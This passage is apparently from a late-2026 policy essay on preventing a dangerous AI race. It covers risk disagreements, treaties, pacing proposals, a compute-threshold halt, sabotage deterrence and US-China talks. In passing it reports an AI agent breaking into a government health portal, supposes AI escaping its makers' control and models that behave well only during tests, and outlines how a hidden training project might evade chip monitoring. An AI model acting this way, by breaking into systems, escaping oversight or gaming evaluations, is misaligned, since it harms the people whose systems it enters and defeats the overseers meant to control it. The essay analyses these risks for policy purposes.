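The two-state game assumes that both sides agree on the risk. If they disagree, one optimistic government can start a race that the other considers very dangerous. Suppose one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, and each thinks the risk is the same however many states race. The optimistic government expects 4.25 from racing alone and 3 from restraint, so it races. If the worried government knows this, it expects −2 from holding back and −1.2 from joining in, so it races too.

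More participants make this worse, because the most optimistic of 20 governments will probably be more optimistic than the most optimistic of two. Governments also have reasons to misstate their views. One that is behind might exaggerate the danger to make its rival stop, so the rival might dismiss even an honest warning.

Evidence could bring the estimates closer together, but evidence about AI is hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that tests are often inaccurate. A government could also discover too late that a rival had broken into its systems. Even an unfounded fear of a rival's breakthrough could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

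Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently from the people they govern. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as the only chance of living much longer. For that leader, *W* could be very large, which would raise the threshold for restraint.

Acknowledging the danger may not be enough to stop a race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment although both admit that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, extreme uncertainty should make investors wait. Tan explains the opposite behaviour with a model of a contest in which each side hurries to act before the other.

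### When one defector is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers a safety treaty fanciful. He thinks a state could break out of one too easily, because a few months' lead might leave everyone else permanently behind. Under an ordinary arms-control agreement, the other parties can respond to cheating by building more weapons themselves, but that response may come too late if the cheating state has already built a superintelligence.

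This objection is serious, but it is strongest when *x* is low. If both sides think a breakout would probably destroy the state that attempted it, they have little reason to try. Aschenbrenner's concern becomes much stronger if a state can reduce the risk in secret, for example by discovering a control method that it doesn't share. That state could then have a reason to cheat that nobody else knew about.

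*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states and companies publicly agree in advance to punish any defector by more than it gained. In the two-state game, a penalty of 3 would reduce the lone racer's prize from 5 to 2. Each state would then do best to show restraint if the other did, even with no risk of catastrophe.

It would be hard to find anyone able to punish the owner of a superintelligence, but Manheim suggests that the superintelligence itself might do it. The agreement would probably appear in the AI's training data, where its makers might find it hard to hide. If the AI shared broadly human values, it would understand that its makers had broken a widely accepted agreement, and it could withhold rewards from them or take away what they had gained. States considering a breakout would have to take this risk into account beforehand.

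A government that planned to cheat would presumably try to train an AI loyal only to that government. Manheim considers this self-defeating, since an AI that ignores promises is not trustworthy. But an AI could obey its owners without keeping their promises to foreigners, and many governments already employ people who do this. If the AI is misaligned, its makers will lose control of it regardless of any agreement. Manheim claims only that the proposal could shift incentives at least slightly. It requires little enough effort to be worth trying, but no state should rely on it for its safety.

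### The same premises can justify force

Someone who believes that defence will fail, and that a single defector can ruin everyone, might choose coercion over a treaty. In the two-state game with a 20% risk, a state facing a racer expects a payoff of −2 if it holds back and −1.2 if it races too. If it could instead restore joint restraint by bombing the racer's data centres, it would prefer this to racing as long as the war reduced its payoff by less than 4.2, which is more than peaceful restraint is worth to it.

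The attacking state might also be wrong about the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a rival's breakthrough could cause a preventive attack even if the breakthrough was impossible. Mueller considers three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack looks likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for instance by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is the least suitable way to deter covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

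The premises could also support making one country dominant, since a country that controlled all advanced AI would not have to rely on others' restraint. Barnett and Scher compare an American project of this kind with an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the project's risks of losing control, causing a war and locking in a bad regime as high, and its risk of misuse as low. They rate the halt's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium and its other risks as low.

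These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, and they would not apply to a halt that several capable states ignored. Barnett and Scher also describe a halt as difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy. But by their account, the American project would have to keep its lead, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep its AI under control, turn its lead into actual dominance and resist becoming authoritarian. If it had a 90% chance of managing each of these, independently of the others, it would have a 48% chance of managing all seven. That is about the same as the chance that 14 states would all keep a treaty if each independently had a 95% chance of complying.

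## Forms that international cooperation could take

States can cooperate against dangerous AI without agreeing to stop building it, but the fewer limits they accept, the more their defences have to withstand. The table lists the main proposals from least to most restrictive.

| Form of cooperation | What states agree | How they check | What follows a breach | What defences must still handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
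| Alerts and shared research | To warn each other of serious incidents and share safety methods | Hardly at all | Loss of trust | Almost everything |
| Mutual restraint | Not to attack each other's AI projects or threaten each other's survival | Intelligence services | Retaliation or a damaged reputation | Terrorists, accidents and hostile AI |
| Paced development | To test new models and limit how fast AI improves | Evaluators inside AI companies | Governments block further training | Dangers that the tests miss, and states that don't take part |
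| A halt | To train no AI above a set size | Chip monitoring and inspections | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Existing AI and hidden projects |

### Alerts, crisis channels and shared research

The United States and China have started with the least demanding form of cooperation, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials valued the talks partly for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably know this, which gives them a reason to reveal little.

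On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. It would cover AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier to accept. Within a week, President Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

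The participants in RAND's crisis exercise wanted a channel to Beijing prepared in advance. A prompt warning could stop a government from mistaking an escaped AI for a foreign attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

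A government also has reason not to report an escape, because doing so would reveal that one of its companies has a model capable of escaping and has failed to contain it. And it can report only what it knows. Australia's government did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. A hotline between governments would therefore be of little use unless companies had to report to their own governments first.

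American officials wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks with China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). This is harder than sharing test methods, because monitoring good enough to catch criminals might also expose the two governments' own hacking. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

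Joint safety research requires even less trust and no inspectors, because anyone can test a published method. The Singapore Consensus, which researchers first published in 2025 and updated in 2026, lists research priorities that people from rival countries could agree on. The first version grouped them into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems already in use. But the Consensus doesn't oblige any government to fund the research or any company to wait for the results.

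In November, Trump and Xi went slightly further and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a ban on launching major operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a strike carefully or approved whatever the AI recommended. The agreement also covers only military uses of AI, whereas a loss of control could begin in a company's data centre.

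### Promises not to attack or dominate

If a state fears the AI that its rival is building, it might attack before the rival finishes. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to launch such an attack. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make itself resilient by dispersing and hardening its data centres, protecting its infrastructure and practising how to operate with damaged systems. A state that broke the promise would face retaliation, because no first strike could remove its victim's ability to hit back.

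This plan puts no limit on AI development. It relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, faster in some fields than others, so that no state suddenly gains an overwhelming advantage. Mazarr expected a series of smaller AI-related threats to begin within months, and this year's break-ins by AI agents fit that forecast. The assumption of gradual progress now looks less safe, because METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change the situation.

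Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, which needs no treaty, has the same limit as Mazarr's plan. Both could make war between states less likely, but they leave each state to cope alone with any hostile AI that a company builds by mistake.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the fear of what the winner of an AI race would do. "Restraint" in the paper means that the United States would not threaten another country's survival, even if AI made that easy, though it could still build such AI.

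They argue that such a promise could prevent a war without being fully convincing. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance of destruction is then 10%. If American promises lowered the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 4%. Leaders who would go to war over a 10% danger might tolerate a 4% danger.

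Making the promise believable is harder. A public commitment usually works because a government that breaks it damages its reputation, but that damage may seem small compared with the chance to dominate the world. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had that much power, or lose an election to people who never agreed to the promise.

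Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would remove the option. Developers could, for example, include respect for other countries' sovereignty in the rules they train their AI to follow. A rival would want to check that the finished model followed those rules, which might require access to one of the country's most secret systems. The rival would also have to trust the companies. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power, although a private firm had built it.

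No such promise would bind an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

### Slower development with outside checks

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing roughly as controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He proposes a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace. The United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

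Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies, and limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. The government could block training that looked too risky. Anthropic has already let evaluators in voluntarily, but most of the plan depends on Congress.

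Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put 60-day and 14-day waits into the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

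Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. At the rate implied by the 60-day result, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months after every model. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the 14-day wait produced more delay per day of waiting than the 60-day one.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50, and he wants the car to stop.

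A delay at one company achieves even less. Anthropic has postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved over 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, and its rivals don't have to wait. The purpose of the delay was to secure Anthropic's own model better, and the estimate doesn't measure what the company might gain from that.

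Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law would probably not be enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

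Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This effect is real but limited, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

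Paced development would be enough only if evaluators recognised a dangerous model and developers could make it safe in the time gained. Defenders would still have to deal with any model that behaved well only during the tests.

### A halt on the way to superintelligence

The most demanding proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, people could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

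The United States and China would lead the coalition and govern it through an executive council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI computing, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Scher and colleagues think nearly every country would have to take part. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

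The rules depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

These limits would prohibit training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous.

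Inspectors can't see operations directly, so they would monitor chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Authorities would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

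At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, so inspectors would need to visit less often.

Limiting computing power would not be enough by itself. Better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 after just over four years, and developers could train it without seeking permission. A single discovery can also bring years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required operations to about a seventh.

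The treaty would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits easier to evade. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use ordinary intelligence methods. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

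If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt or slow its project. The treaty would also keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from countries outside it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers and control computing, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

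### Finding hidden projects

A small group of chips is easy to hide but not very useful. If each H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision, a group of 16 would take about two years to reach the prohibited level. But it would pass the level that requires approval in just over a week, and it would be too small for the monitoring rules to apply.

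A government could hide 100 such groups in ordinary buildings and link them over the internet. If linking them lost no efficiency, they could perform 10^24 operations in about a week, using roughly $50 million worth of chips. That would produce a forbidden model, but probably not one much more dangerous than existing models. The same chips would need about 20 years for a run 1,000 times as large. A secret project would therefore have to rely mainly on better methods, which are much harder to detect than chips.

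The chance of catching a larger project depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose spies and inspectors together have a 30% chance of finding it each year. A project that needs ten years would have only a 3% chance of staying hidden, compared with 34% for one that needs three years and 84% for one that needs six months.

The main drawback of letting countries keep their chips is that a country that broke the agreement could use them to move quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this, and that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might force the violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose the weaker rule because it would let people keep using existing AI and because governments would be more likely to sign.

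A state can violate a treaty on a large scale without being caught if nobody inspects its facilities. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got a detailed account of it only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Detecting a secret AI project might be easier, because a large data centre uses far more electricity than a laboratory and an AI treaty could provide for inspections, which the convention did not. But researchers developing better AI methods could be hard to tell apart from other programmers.

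Existing models may be the biggest problem. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty mainly to control training. They warn that once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it. That would require much more intrusive monitoring. AI already contributes so much to research at companies such as Anthropic that the treaty may need those controls from the start. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they expected delay to weaken it.

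Even if countries halted the development of more capable AI, hospitals and power companies would still need protection from attackers using today's models. But those attackers' abilities would be roughly known, so defending against them would be much easier than defending against a superintelligence.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

States that can't agree on restraint might try to enforce it on each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". It argues that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting a training run or by hacking or bombing a data centre. States that expected this would not try to get too far ahead.

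Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. Such threats may not deter terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues rely on keeping chips and dangerous models out of terrorists' hands.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. They argue that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

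False alarms could be frequent. Suppose 5% of the projects that a government watches are real bids for dominance. If its spies identify 90% of those, but also raise the alarm about 10% of the harmless ones, about two thirds of the alarms will be false. If the government attacked at every alarm, it would start most of its conflicts over harmless projects.

Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Peace between nuclear powers depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas this strategy relies on first strikes. The strategy also conflicts with Mazarr's own plan, because dispersing and hardening data centres makes them more difficult to sabotage. A government has to choose between protecting its AI projects from attack and leaving them exposed enough to reassure its rivals.

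Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the first objection, since a covert operation can spoil a training run without destroying hundreds of buildings. But Stuxnet set Iran back by less than three months, and a delay of a few months would not matter much if the victim could start again.

In a later reply to their critics, quoted by Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". This is a good reason not to rely on promises alone, but Patell and Guest object that the argument overlooks what governments could do to build trust.

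The threat of sabotage could also lead to an agreement, because two governments that feared attacks on their data centres might prefer to admit inspectors. Inspections would reduce false alarms and provide the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues want. The proposed halt would still depend on disrupting illegal projects if sanctions failed, but the parties would have agreed in advance what counts as a violation, and inspectors would usually have looked for evidence before anyone attacked.

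### Politics in late 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has at least 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

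Several heads of AI companies have since gone further than their employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules for their own benefit.

Sacks's charge has some basis, because a large company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But a waiting period for frontier models would mainly burden companies like Anthropic. Sacks could be right about the companies' motives and still be wrong about the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

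Trump accepts some cooperation but very little restraint. In mid-September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026), but less than two weeks later he agreed to the incident channel with Xi. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a similar gap between the private talks and the president's public statements. By early November, Trump had no objection to guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

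EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. China sounds more willing to coordinate, but that does not mean it would support a halt. Roytburg also reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, which would make it awkward for China to join a treaty that restricts who can have AI models.

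At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, over 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on firm limits for AI by the end of 2026. Governments are unlikely to meet that deadline while the United States rejects global rules. The General Assembly has also created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither can stop a country from training a model.

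The American government still treats a lead over China as a form of defence. Bessent said in November that American companies needed to stay ahead to protect the country from dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where import duties and the future of a tariff truce could draw their attention away from AI.
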